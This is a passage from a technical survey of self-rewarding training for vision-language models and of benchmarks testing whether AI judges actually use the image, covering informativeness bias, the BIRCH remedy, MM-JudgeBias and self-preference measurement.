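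| Open model, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| OmniLMM 12B, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4V's ratings in VLFeedback | 92.3% | 37.9% |

People counted as agreeing if they found the preferred answer at least as good as the other, so ties raise these percentages. The result for VLFeedback doesn't show that the open model grades better than GPT-4V, because VLFeedback's ratings also cover helpfulness and its answers came from a dozen different models.

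The sampling step mattered too. Yu and colleagues took prompts from the human-labelled dataset RLHF-V and built pairs from the student's own answers. After training on these pairs, the student invented objects in 10.1% of its descriptions. When they replaced the preferred answers with ones that people had corrected, the figure was 25.7%, even though the corrected answers were more accurate. They suspect that the replacements added superficial differences for the student to learn. Scoring answers by the number of rejected claims also worked better than using the share of claims rejected (13.3% against 27.1%), perhaps because adding obvious truths lowers an answer's share of errors.

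### Calibrated Self-Rewarding

A model can also score its own sentences with the probabilities it assigned while writing them. Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, multiply the probabilities of all $N$ tokens in a sentence $s$:

$$R_T(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(r_i \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the image with the prompt, and $r_i$ is the $i$-th token. The score is high when each word was easy to predict from what came before. If a model relies on its language training, "kettle" is easy to predict in a description of a kitchen, so a description that wrongly mentions a kettle can score higher than one that correctly mentions something unusual. The product also shrinks with length. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, and twenty give 0.12.

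To counter this, Zhou and colleagues add a score from CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to give matching images and texts similar vectors. With $\mathcal{F}_I(x_v)$ as the vector for the image and $\mathcal{F}_T(s)$ as the vector for the sentence, the relevance score is

$$R_I(s) = \max\big(100 \cos(\mathcal{F}_I(x_v), \mathcal{F}_T(s)),\, 0\big),$$

and the combined reward is

$$R(s) = \lambda R_I(s) + (1-\lambda) R_T(s), \qquad \lambda = 0.9.$$

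(As printed, $R_I$ can reach 100 while $R_T$ stays below 1. The paper reports average rewards near 0.5, so the terms were probably rescaled.) The student writes several candidates for each sentence, keeps the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, and continues from those. The complete answers with the highest and lowest total scores form a preference pair for DPO. The next round uses the updated student on the same 13,000 or so images and prompts.

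The averages below cover twelve scores, each converted to a 100-point scale. The 13B model's averages were calculated from its individual scores in the same way. The last two columns show the share of captions that mention an object that isn't in the image, as measured by CHAIR, which compares captions with known object labels.

| Round | Average, 7B | Average, 13B | Invented object, 7B | Invented object, 13B |
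|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.61 | 68.08 | 48.8% | 48.3% |
| 1 | 71.02 | 71.00 | 26.6% | 36.0% |
| 2 | 71.74 | 70.97 | 23.0% | 36.0% |
| 3 | 72.09 | 71.95 | 21.0% | 28.0% |
| 4 | 72.24 | 71.78 | 19.0% | 27.4% |
| 5 | 72.39 | 71.73 | 18.3% | 28.0% |

The first round produced about three quarters of the 7B model's total gain. After the third round, the 7B model improved only slightly, nearly all of it on CHAIR, and the 13B model got slightly worse. Zhou and colleagues describe this levelling off as convergence.

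They also tested self-rewarding without CLIP, by showing the student two of its answers and asking which was better. This also reduced the share of captions with invented objects, to 24.0% for the 7B model. But on LLaVA's harder test set of open-ended questions, the 7B model fell from 63.4 to 61.2 and the 13B model from 70.7 to 65.6. With the combined reward, their scores rose to 71.1 and 74.7, respectively.

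CLIP is an outside grader, so this isn't pure self-feedback, and results improved as Zhou and colleagues gave CLIP's score more weight. But CLIP isn't very independent of the student, because their image encoders match and any detail the encoder loses is missing from both scores. CLIP also gives a whole sentence a single similarity score, so a sentence about two mugs, a toaster and a kettle can still match a picture of a kitchen quite well even if some of those objects aren't in it.

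### Vision-SR1 and the description test

Li and colleagues reward the description separately from the answer. The student receives an image and a question, and writes a description, its reasoning and a final answer. Then the same model gets the question and its own description, without the image, and must answer again. The description earns a reward of 1 if this second answer is correct and 0 otherwise:

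$$r_{\text{visual}} = \mathbb{1}\big[f_\theta(c, q) = a^*\big]$$

In this formula, $c$ is the description, $q$ the question, $f_\theta$ the student, and $a^*$ the known correct answer. The student grades its own description, but the correct answers come from 24 existing datasets with about 47,000 examples. The student's original answer earns a separate reward. The training algorithm compares each description reward with the average description reward, and each answer reward with the average answer reward, so that a good answer doesn't hide a poor description.

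The description reward helped MiMo-VL-7B more than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model from a different family. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 41.5 over seven tests before training, 50.7 with a reward for the final answer alone, and 52.2 with the description reward added, so most of its improvement came from ordinary training on the known answers. MiMo-VL-7B averaged 44.4, 46.0 and 49.5, gaining more from the description reward than from the answer reward.

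The check misses any false statement that doesn't affect the second answer. If the question is "How many mugs are there?" and the image shows two mugs and no kettle, a description that reports two mugs and a kettle still earns full reward. So does a description that contains a lucky guess at the answer, because the second pass only has to repeat it. Almost any description earns the reward when the model can answer the question from general knowledge, and even a useless one sometimes earns it by chance when the question is multiple-choice. The check can also penalize a faithful description if the model reasons badly from it.

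Li and colleagues measured part of this problem by counting correct answers that came with an inadequate description, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. For the 7B model, they report an average of 9.8% with the description reward and 10.1% without it, but the seven rates they list average about 8.7% in both cases. For a 3B model, the listed rates average 8.4% with the reward and 9.1% without it. The description reward raised test scores, but there is little sign that it stopped models from answering without adequate descriptions.

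### Longer runs in 2026

Later systems let the model write its own questions as well. In Marvo, which Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward*, introduced in October 2026, two copies of one model train in turn. A challenger looks at an unlabelled image and writes a multiple-choice question with its answer. A solver learns to answer it, using Python code to crop, enlarge or otherwise examine the picture. The challenger's reward is

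$$r = \pi^{\text{tools}}(y \mid I, x) - \pi^{\text{no tools}}(y \mid I, x),$$

the solver's probability of giving the proposed answer $y$ to question $x$ about image $I$ when it can use the tools, minus the same probability when it can't. This favours questions that need a closer look.

Over three rounds, the overall score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 36.6 to 40.1, then 41.6, then 43.7. Yang and colleagues then continued to eight rounds. On V*, which tests the ability to find small details in large images, the score fell from 78.5 in round six to 72.3 in round seven, then partly recovered to 74.4 in round eight. On a short version of MathVision, a set of competition mathematics problems, it fell from 27.3 in round five to 23.7 in round eight. The score on a third test declined slightly, and the score on a fourth, WeMath, ended about a point higher. V* has only 191 questions, so the drop in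 round seven amounts to about 12 answers. The scores suggest that the eight-round run used the 7B model, which had started at 72.7 on V*. If so, its V* score in round seven was slightly below where it started.

The answers in the training data also got worse. Yang and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, answer the challenger's questions. It matched the challenger's answer on 68.5% of them in round one, 58.7% in round five and 43.6% in round eight. Some of this decline may have come from harder questions, which the larger model would also get wrong more often. Yang and colleagues attribute the falling scores to the worsening data. The timing fits, but they didn't test this explanation by repeating the late rounds with corrected answers.

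Marvo's filter helps explain how wrong answers survive. The solver tries each question four times, and the question stays only if the solver gives the proposed answer at least once but not every time. Suppose the challenger's answer is wrong and the solver makes the same mistake 30% of the time. The question then passes with probability $1 - 0.7^4 - 0.3^4$, or about 75%, and training rewards the mistake. If the proposed answer is correct and the solver gives it 95% of the time, the question passes only about 19% of the time. As the solver improves, the filter discards more questions with correct answers, while questions with shared mistakes continue to pass.

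A majority vote among the student's own answers has a similar weakness. If five of eight answers mention the kettle, the vote rewards mentioning it. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Self-Evolution of MLLMs via Continuous Softened Retracing reSampling* (2026) describes this as a cycle of confirmation bias that often ends in collapse, with the model no longer exploring other solutions. *RISE* (2026) describes the process as much more fragile in vision-language models than in text models, because the questions a model invents must also match an image.

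*EVE* (Heng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gets its correct answers from running a program rather than from the model itself. The challenger writes a program that edits an image, for example by rotating or cropping it, with four possible settings. The solver gets the original image, the program and one edited version, and must say which settings produced that version. Over five rounds, the average score of Qwen3-VL-8B went from 66.48 to 67.46, 68.21, 68.43, 68.69 and 68.68. In the same paper's comparison, VisPlay, which relies on the model's own answers, went from the same starting score to 67.63, 67.45 and 67.69 over three rounds. Heng and colleagues claim that methods like VisPlay typically degrade after two or three rounds, but these figures show a plateau rather than a decline. EVE's answers are reliable, but they concern edits to a picture, so they can't correct a model that reports a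 kettle where there is none.

### Why a few improving rounds are weak evidence of stability

Marvo's first three rounds looked healthy, and the decline became clear only from the sixth. Most of the other experiments in this section stopped after three to five rounds. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) notes that several self-training projects with text models also found that gains stalled or reversed when training went on for many rounds.

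Early gains can come from a limited supply of easy corrections. Once training has removed the errors that the grader recognises, it accepts a larger share of those that remain, and further rounds may reinforce them. Test scores can hide this for a while. In round one, nearly a third of Marvo's training answers were already wrong according to the larger model, yet the solver improved.

The steadier results also came from loops where some of the feedback didn't come from the updated student. In RLAIF-V, the updated student wrote new answers each round, but the original OmniLMM kept grading them, so the grader couldn't change with the student. Calibrated Self-Rewarding kept CLIP fixed, Vision-SR1 kept its reference answers, and EVE relied on running code. Four good rounds with a fixed grader don't show what would happen if each new student graded the next. A direct test would replace the grader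 every round, continue well after scores level off, and have people check a sample of the training answers each round.

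## Tests of whether judges look at the image

In RLAIF-V, training could remove an invented kettle from the model's answers only if the grader rejected the claim that the image showed one. Researchers don't have to train a student on a judge's verdicts to check whether the judge catches such errors. They can compare the verdicts with people's, or deliberately change an answer or an image and see whether the verdict changes as it should.

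### Agreement with people and planted changes

To measure a judge's agreement with people, researchers collect pairs of answers to questions about images, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and count how often the judge picks the same one. Guessing gives 50%. Because the answers come from real models, the test resembles the work judges do in practice. But a judge can often pick the answer people preferred by reading the text alone because, as Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) point out in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, the answer that fits the image is usually also the more fluent one in such collections. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, also found many errors in the human labels of two widely used collections. In one case, the answer labelled as better counted 27 flags in a photograph that clearly shows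 many more.

Researchers can plant a change in the description or the image and know in advance how a sound judge should react. If they add a kettle that isn't in the photo to a correct description of a kitchen, or keep the description and swap the photo, the score should fall. If they only paraphrase the description, the score should stay the same. These tests show what the judge's verdict depends on, but only for the kinds of error the researchers thought of. A judge may also fail to react because the change is too small for it to see, rather than because it ignores the image. The tests also don't measure how often the judge is right about ordinary answers.

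### Where current judges stand

The early benchmarks of agreement date from 2024. MLLM-as-a-Judge has 4,414 image-and-instruction pairs from 14 datasets, with answers from six models. VL-RewardBench has 1,247 comparisons, chosen because several smaller models got them wrong. *Learning What Matters* (2026) lists VL-RewardBench scores of 65.8% for GPT-4o and 67.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o scored 49.1% on the benchmark's general instructions, no better than guessing.

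Multimodal RewardBench 2 is a newer test with four parts: generated images, edited images, answers that mix text with images, and reasoning. *MJ1* (2026) reports average scores of 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 70.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports 59.7% for GPT-4o, and Khanbayov and Kurban report over 90% for people. On the reasoning part, which is closest to grading answers about a picture, Gemini 3 Pro scored 79.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.6%. Judges are improving, and models newer than Gemini 3 Pro may have narrowed the gap to people further.

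Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 70.5% on VL-RewardBench in *You Only Judge Once* (2026), but Zou and colleagues measured 57.55%. Zou and colleagues had corrected some of the labels, and the 70.5% averages category scores rather than individual questions. These differences seem too small to explain a 13-point gap, so the wording of the judge's instructions probably also matters. Training data can distort scores too. According to *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, 326 of the 1,247 pairs in VL-RewardBench also appear in RLAIF-V's training set, so a judge trained on that set has already seen about a quarter of the test.

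Judges can agree less with people when they mark single answers as correct or incorrect. In *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle several kinds of media, a Gemini judge agreed with people on 70.8% of answers overall and 66.5% in the image category. Scott's $\pi$, which like Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28 for images.

### Informativeness bias

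Zou and colleagues first gave judges the question and both answers without the image. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 66.45% to 65.46% on MLLM-as-a-Judge and from 61.12% to 57.92% on VL-RewardBench. Among six judges, the largest drop on either benchmark was about 4 points, and LLaVA-1.6-34B scored a point higher on MLLM-as-a-Judge without the image. So either the text is usually enough to identify the better answer, or the judges make little use of the image even when they have it.

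To find out what the judges relied on, Zou and colleagues looked at how informative each answer was, meaning how far it went beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. They asked GPT-4o to pick the more informative answer in each pair, giving it only the text and telling it to ignore correctness. On 100 pairs from each benchmark, people agreed with its choices 91% and 94% of the time.

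They then split the pairs by the human verdict. In the informativeness-driven subset (IDS), people preferred the more informative answer. In the correctness-driven subset (CDS), people preferred the less informative one, presumably because the fuller answer was wrong. Informativeness bias is the difference between the judge's accuracy on the two:

$$\text{IB} = \text{Acc}_{\text{IDS}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{CDS}}$$

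A judge that is equally accurate on both subsets has a bias of zero. GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of the informativeness-driven pairs in MLLM-as-a-Judge and 26.3% of the correctness-driven ones, a bias of 59.0 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 40.6 points and Phi-4-multimodal, a smaller open model, 29.5.

Of every 100 pairs in MLLM-as-a-Judge, about 68 are informativeness-driven and 32 are correctness-driven. GPT-4o gets about 58 of the 68 right and about 8 of the 32, for a total of 66. A program that always chose the more informative answer would get 68 right without receiving an image. If the two kinds of pair were equally common, GPT-4o's accuracy would fall to about 56%.

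More informative answers tend to be longer, and judges of text are known to favour length. To separate the effect of length from that of informativeness, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer with repetition and kept only pairs that differed by at most five words. GPT-4o's bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7, so length explains only part of the bias.

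The instructions also contribute to the bias. A common judging prompt asks for accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail, and a judge can assess all of these except accuracy without the image. People given the same criteria gave more weight to accuracy. However, they may sometimes have preferred the less informative answer because it was brief rather than because it was more accurate.

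### When the judge can recognise the error

Zou and colleagues report that judges favour the more informative answer even when they can recognise that it conflicts with the image. In one example, the question is what a park is called. Answer A is that the name isn't visible. Answer B is a name, with the false claim that it is inscribed on a bench. People chose A, but the judge chose B. Yet when the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it correctly replied that the image doesn't show the name.

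They support this finding with several such examples but don't measure how often it happens. Another experiment gives indirect evidence. They had each judge answer the question itself and then compare the two candidates with its own answer. If GPT-4o usually had the right answer but failed to apply it, this should have corrected most of its mistakes on correctness-driven pairs, but its accuracy on them rose only from 26.3% to 31.8%. This is a weak test of whether it had the right answer, because the judge's own answer often leaves out the detail in dispute. Still, the small gain suggests that the park example may not be typical of the errors.

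Fuller answers often include reasons. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a plausible explanation generally makes judges more willing to accept both right and wrong answers.

### BIRCH

Zou and colleagues propose a remedy, BIRCH, in which the judge corrects the candidate answers before comparing them. Suppose the question about the kitchen photograph is "What is on the counter?" Answer A is "Two mugs and a toaster." Answer B is "Two mugs, a toaster and a black kettle, so someone is probably about to make tea." A judge with informativeness bias is likely to choose B.

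Under BIRCH, the judge checks each answer against the photograph and removes or corrects whatever the image doesn't support. It leaves A unchanged and rewrites B as "Two mugs and a toaster; no kettle is visible." It merges the corrected answers into a single text, the anchor, that keeps every valid detail from both, and then compares the original answers with it. B's mention of a kettle now contradicts a written statement, so the judge can find the error by comparing two texts, and it chooses A.

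Including the details from both candidates is what distinguishes an anchor from the judge's own answer. If B had correctly mentioned a wooden counter, the judge's own answer might have left the counter out, and the judge might then have treated a true detail as unsupported. The results for GPT-4o on MLLM-as-a-Judge show this problem:

| Method | Overall accuracy | Informativeness-driven pairs | Correctness-driven pairs | Bias |
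|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 |
| Own answer as reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% | 48.9 |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% | 44.8 |

Across eight judges and both benchmarks, BIRCH raised accuracy by about 2.6 to 9.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 67.63% to 73.37% on MLLM-as-a-Judge and from 57.55% to 61.49% on VL-RewardBench. Bias fell most for Llama 3.2 Vision 90B, by 17 points. In a timing test with another open model, BIRCH roughly doubled the time per comparison, from 3.87 to 7.47 seconds.

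Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o did worse than chance on correctness-driven pairs. The judge writes the anchor itself, so if it misreads an object, the error stays in the anchor and makes the false answer look complete. In one failure that Zou and colleagues describe, the correct figure was 5,200 million, but the anchor still contained the wrong figure of 5.2 million from one of the answers. They also corrected the benchmark's labels by hand before testing, which was sensible given the errors, but it means that BIRCH's designers helped decide which verdicts counted as right.

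### MM-JudgeBias

Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, have a judge score one answer from 1 to 10, change part of the input, and have it score the answer again. The benchmark has 1,804 examples drawn from 29 existing datasets and covers nine kinds of change. Five of these remove or replace something the judge needs, so a sound judge should lower its score. The measure for these changes is Bias-Deviation:

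$$\text{BD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\max(y - \hat{y},\, 0)}{y - 1}\right]$$

Here $y$ is the original score, which must be above 1, and $\hat{y}$ is the score after the change. If an answer's score drops from 9 to 7 when a black rectangle replaces the photograph, the result is $2/8 = 0.25$. A drop from 9 to 1 gives $8/8 = 1$, the maximum.

The other four changes shouldn't affect the score, and the measure for these is Bias-Conformity:

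$$\text{BC} = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{|y - \hat{y}|}{\max(y - 1,\, 10 - y)}\right]$$

An unchanged score gives 1, and the same drop from 9 to 7 gives 0.75. In both cases, higher is better.

The averages below cover all 26 models, some of which were tested both with and without extended reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 used a high reasoning setting.

| Bias type | Change to the input | Score should | All judges | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
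|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominance | Black image replaces the picture | fall | 0.287 | 0.912 | 0.192 |
| Image-dominance | Question removed | fall | 0.317 | 0.278 | 0.211 |
| Response-dominance | Picture and question both removed | fall | 0.547 | 0.988 | 0.200 |
| Instruction-misalignment | Unrelated question | fall | 0.976 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| Image-misalignment | Unrelated picture | fall | 0.516 | 0.955 | 0.296 |
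| Detail-description | Caption of the picture added to the question | stay | 0.856 | 0.936 | 0.911 |
| Unnecessary-image | Unrelated picture added to a text-only task | stay | 0.905 | 0.947 | 0.961 |
| Visual-transformation | Picture altered without changing its meaning | stay | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.867 |
| Texture-insertion | Words from the question printed on the picture | stay | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.908 |
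| Average of all nine | | | 0.679 | 0.869 | 0.616 |

Judges almost always detected an answer to a different question (0.976), but reacted only about half as strongly to an answer about a different picture (0.516). Detecting the wrong question only requires comparing the question and answer as text, while detecting the wrong picture requires looking at the image. GPT-5.1's result of 0.192 for the black image means that an answer it had scored 9 would typically lose only about 1.5 points.

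The averages in the bottom row make the judges look better than they are. A judge that never changed its score would get 0 on the first five types and 1 on the other four, for an average of 0.44. The lowest average in the benchmark, 0.539 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, is not far above that.

Scores differ widely between model families. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 0.869 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.858, while OpenAI's o3 scored 0.675. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the benchmark's questions, which people then filtered and revised, so the Gemini judges might have had a slight advantage. Extended reasoning usually helped, raising Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.815 to 0.858. LLaVA-Critic was trained specifically as a judge but still scored low, and its 72B version (0.628) did worse than its 7B version (0.647).

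A number may not be the right response to a black image, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test with three judges that could also decline to give a score. The judges declined in 6.5% to 26.1% of cases, and their overall averages on the remaining cases were slightly lower than before. Instructions to inspect the question, image and answer one by one raised GPT-5 mini's average from 0.612 to 0.645 and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 0.660 to 0.726.

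### Scoring one answer or comparing two

Most hallucinations are smaller errors than the mismatch created by replacing a whole picture. For *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) planted single errors in otherwise good answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 prompts about images, then wrote flawed versions that, for example, changed a dalmatian to a labrador, moved a book from under a table to on top of it, or added a statue to a park. People reviewed every flawed version and discarded those whose errors were too obvious. The benchmark also includes a similar set for image generation, bringing the total to more than 4,000 examples and 40 kinds of error.

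Khan and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B as judges. When a judge scored answers one at a time, it failed if it gave the flawed answer the same score as the original. When a judge compared the two answers, the researchers ran the comparison in both orders, and the judge passed only if it chose only the original. When a judge scored the flawed answer with the original as a reference, it failed if it gave a perfect score. The table shows failure rates for answers about images.

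| Method | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-397B | Range for the four judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring, simple prompt | 32.3% | 40.6% | 32.3–44.1% |
| Scoring on named criteria | 27.8% | 33.3% | 24.6–33.3% |
| Comparison, simple prompt | 13.1% | 14.3% | 13.1–22.8% |
| Comparison on named criteria | 11.6% | 13.7% | 11.6–15.7% |
| Scoring against a reference | 15.1% | 21.8% | 15.1–21.8% |

Pairwise comparison was clearly more reliable than scoring without a reference. Judges failed more often on generated images, and three of them failed more than 50% of the time when they scored with a simple prompt. More reasoning improved the scoring of answers about images but generally made comparisons worse. Judges' written explanations sometimes mentioned an error that left the score unchanged, most often when they were scoring single answers.

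This test favors pairwise comparison. The original and flawed answers are nearly identical, so seeing them side by side makes the difference easy for the judge to find. The judge also can't rely much on informativeness, because both answers contain about the same amount of detail. In Zou and colleagues' pairwise test, by contrast, GPT-4o failed on almost three quarters of the pairs in which the less informative answer was better. The newer test uses stronger judges, but the kind of pair probably matters a great deal too. Comparison should therefore work best on pairs like those in RLAIF-V, where one student model writes both answers in the same style, and less well on answers from different models.

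Khan and colleagues also made harmless changes, such as paraphrases, that should not affect the verdict. With the simple prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores changed after about 57% of these edits, compared with 68% of the edits that introduced real errors. Some of its apparent success at detecting errors may therefore just be instability. In comparisons, the judges rated the original and the harmless edit as equal only 12.0% to 22.5% of the time and otherwise picked a winner. If developers turned those verdicts into preference pairs, many of the pairs would reward differences in wording unrelated to the image.

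### Removing the image or the reference answer

*Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (Noe, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) compares judges' ratings with people's while varying what the judges are given. Its prompts are dangerous only when paired with a picture, such as "Should I jump in front of this?" with a photograph of a train. Five models answered 80 prompts each. Two native speakers rated the answers from 1 to 5, and a third person settled disagreements. Answers rated 1 or 2 counted as unsafe. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o then judged the answers with or without the image, and with or without a reference answer prepared by people.

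Recall is the share of answers people marked unsafe that the judge also marks unsafe, and precision is the share of the judge's verdicts of "unsafe" that people agree with. F1 combines the two, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes.

| What the judge receives | Gemini 3 Flash, macro F1 | Gemini 3 Flash, recall | GPT-4o, macro F1 | GPT-4o, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
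| Image and reference | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Image only | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Reference only | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Neither | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.24 |

Removing the image lowered macro F1 by 0 to 0.06. Removing the reference answer reduced recall much more, from 0.48 to 0.32 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 0.70 to 0.34 for GPT-4o when both models could see the image. A good reference answer usually names the danger, so it can supply much of what the judge would otherwise have to get from the image. Only about one in ten answers, roughly 40, were unsafe, so a change of 0.04 in recall amounts to one or two answers.

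References also caused a new kind of error. GPT-4o began to mark safe but curt replies, such as a plain "No", as unsafe because they differed from a detailed reference. When it also had the image, adding the reference lowered its precision from 0.45 to 0.30. Agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.20–0.30 without references and 0.45–0.55 with them, compared with 0.68 between the two human raters. Noe and colleagues conclude that such judges can't yet replace human evaluation. They also found that GPT-4o overrated GPT-5's answers more than any other model's, which may be a case of family preference.

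### Telling blindness from a missed detail

To test whether a judge uses the image, researchers often edit the picture so that a false answer becomes true. For example, if an answer calls a blue mug red, they recolour the mug red. A sound judge should reject the answer before the edit and accept it afterwards. Khanbayov and Kurban measure this with a Verdict Grounding Score, $V$. To calculate it, they take the share of verdicts that change after such an edit and subtract $N$, the share that change when they only save the image in a new format.

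A low score could mean that the judge ignores pictures, or that it failed to notice the new colour. Khanbayov and Kurban separate these cases with a detection test on the original photograph, where $D$ is how often the judge scores the correct answer above the false one. A judge that can't see the image would manage this at most half the time. Under their assumptions, the rate at which the judge reads the original detail correctly, minus the rate at which it reads the edited detail correctly, is

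$$m = (D - V) - N.$$

For Gemini 3.5 Flash, $D$ averaged 0.87 and $V$ averaged 0.70, and most of the difference came from missed edits ($m = 0.14$). The clearest case of false alarms was Llama 3.2 Vision on a set of only 22 school science questions, where it detected every planted error in the original images but had a grounding score of zero. The formula assumes that the verdict depends on a single visual detail, which is a simplification when a judge reads a long description.

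Missed edits can't explain GPT-5.1's weak reaction to a black image or a completely unrelated picture, because those changes are obvious. Some failures on fine details may occur because the judge doesn't detect the edit. The appropriate remedy would then be better perception or a closer crop of the picture, rather than an instruction to pay attention to it.

### Faults in a judge and faults in a student

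All of these tests have a judge grade answers that the researchers chose in advance, so they don't show whether a student trained on the judge's grades would pick up its faults. Those faults affect training only when they change which of the student's answers gets the higher grade. If none of the student's answers mentions a kettle, it doesn't matter that the judge would have wrongly accepted one. Silkie, for example, improved on tests with fixed answers even though GPT-4V had misjudged some of the images.

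If students do pick up informativeness bias from judges, they should write fuller answers with more unsupported detail. Silkie matches only half of this prediction, since its answers got longer but its hallucination score improved slightly.

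## Measurements of self-preference and shared mistakes

When GPT-4V graded the answers in VLFeedback, it rated its own highest, but it was probably also the best model in the pool. Every test for self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own answers higher than they deserve, has the same problem, because the judge's answers may actually be better. To measure the bias, researchers need an estimate of quality that doesn't come from the judge being tested.

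In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) get that estimate from other models. In their method, Philautia-Eval (from the Greek for self-love), every model in a group writes captions and scores all the captions, including its own. If eleven other judges rate a model's captions as average and the model itself rates them as excellent, the gap suggests self-preference.

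### How Philautia-Eval separates bias from quality

Twelve vision-language models each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs with ten human captions apiece. Each model then scored all 54,000 model-written captions twice, once with the human captions as references and once without, producing 1,296,000 scores between 0 and 1. Averaging them gives a table $\Phi$ with a row for each caption-writing model and a column for each judge.

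The raw averages aren't comparable, because some judges are more lenient than others. DeepSeek-VL2 gave an average score of 0.819 and Molmo 0.490. Some authors also write better captions. Koyama and colleagues therefore standardise the table by judge and then by author, each time subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\Phi_{ij} - \text{mean}_i(\Phi_{ij})}{\text{sd}_i(\Phi_{ij})}, \qquad \tilde{\Phi}_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij} - \text{mean}_j(z_{ij})}{\text{sd}_j(z_{ij})}$$

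Here $i$ is the author and $j$ is the judge. Standardising by judge removes differences in leniency between judges. Standardising by author removes differences in how highly the judges as a group rate each author's captions. The philautia score is $\tilde{\Phi}_{ii}$, where the author and judge are the same model.

The table below shows this for three models, using invented averages. Each cell gives the raw average, the value after standardising by judge, and the final value. Each model's score for its own captions is in bold.

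| Captions by | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.90 → 1.22 → 0.37** | 0.60 → 0.71 → −1.37 | 0.80 → 1.41 → 1.00 |
| B | 0.80 → 0.00 → 0.00 | **0.60 → 0.71 → 1.22** | 0.50 → −0.71 → −1.22 |
| C | 0.70 → −1.22 → −0.37 | 0.30 → −1.41 → −1.00 | **0.50 → −0.71 → 1.37** |

Model A gives its own captions 0.90, the highest number in the table. The other judges also rank A top or joint top, so its philautia score is only 0.37. Model C gives its own captions 0.50, no more than it gives B's, but it has the highest philautia score because the other two judges rank C clearly last.

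In the example, A's three values differ little after the first step (0.71 to 1.41), but the second step rescales every row to the same spread. A philautia score therefore measures how far a judge stands out from the other judges, not how many points it adds to its own work. With $M$ judges, the score cannot exceed $\sqrt{M-1}$, which is 1.41 for three judges and about 3.32 for twelve.

### Every model favoured its own captions

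All twelve models had philautia scores above zero, with and without reference captions. The table omits one of them, Phi-3.5-Vision, which scored 1.26 without references.

| Judge | With reference captions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 2.16 | 1.09 |
| Eagle2-9B | 1.52 | 1.05 |
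| Gemma 3 4B | 1.37 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.19 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |

InternVL2.5-8B's judgments of its own captions differed from the other judges' by almost as much as the method can measure. Providing reference captions did not reliably reduce self-preference. Six of the models in the table favoured themselves more with references, and four favoured themselves less.

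A single unusual judge can change a score considerably. LLaVA-1.5 marked Qwen2.5-VL's captions down so heavily (−3.25) that it widened the spread of that row and shrank every other value in it. When Koyama and colleagues excluded LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL's philautia score rose from 0.49 to 0.93. GPT-4o's low score with references is therefore more trustworthy than Qwen2.5-VL's.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's caption described some wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who isn't in the picture. Most judges scored this caption below their own averages, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it a perfect 1.000. Koyama and colleagues suspect that judges overrate text they assign a high probability, as earlier work found for text-only judges. A model usually assigns a high probability to its own text. But Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have misread the wood again when judging the caption, and a philautia score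 doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

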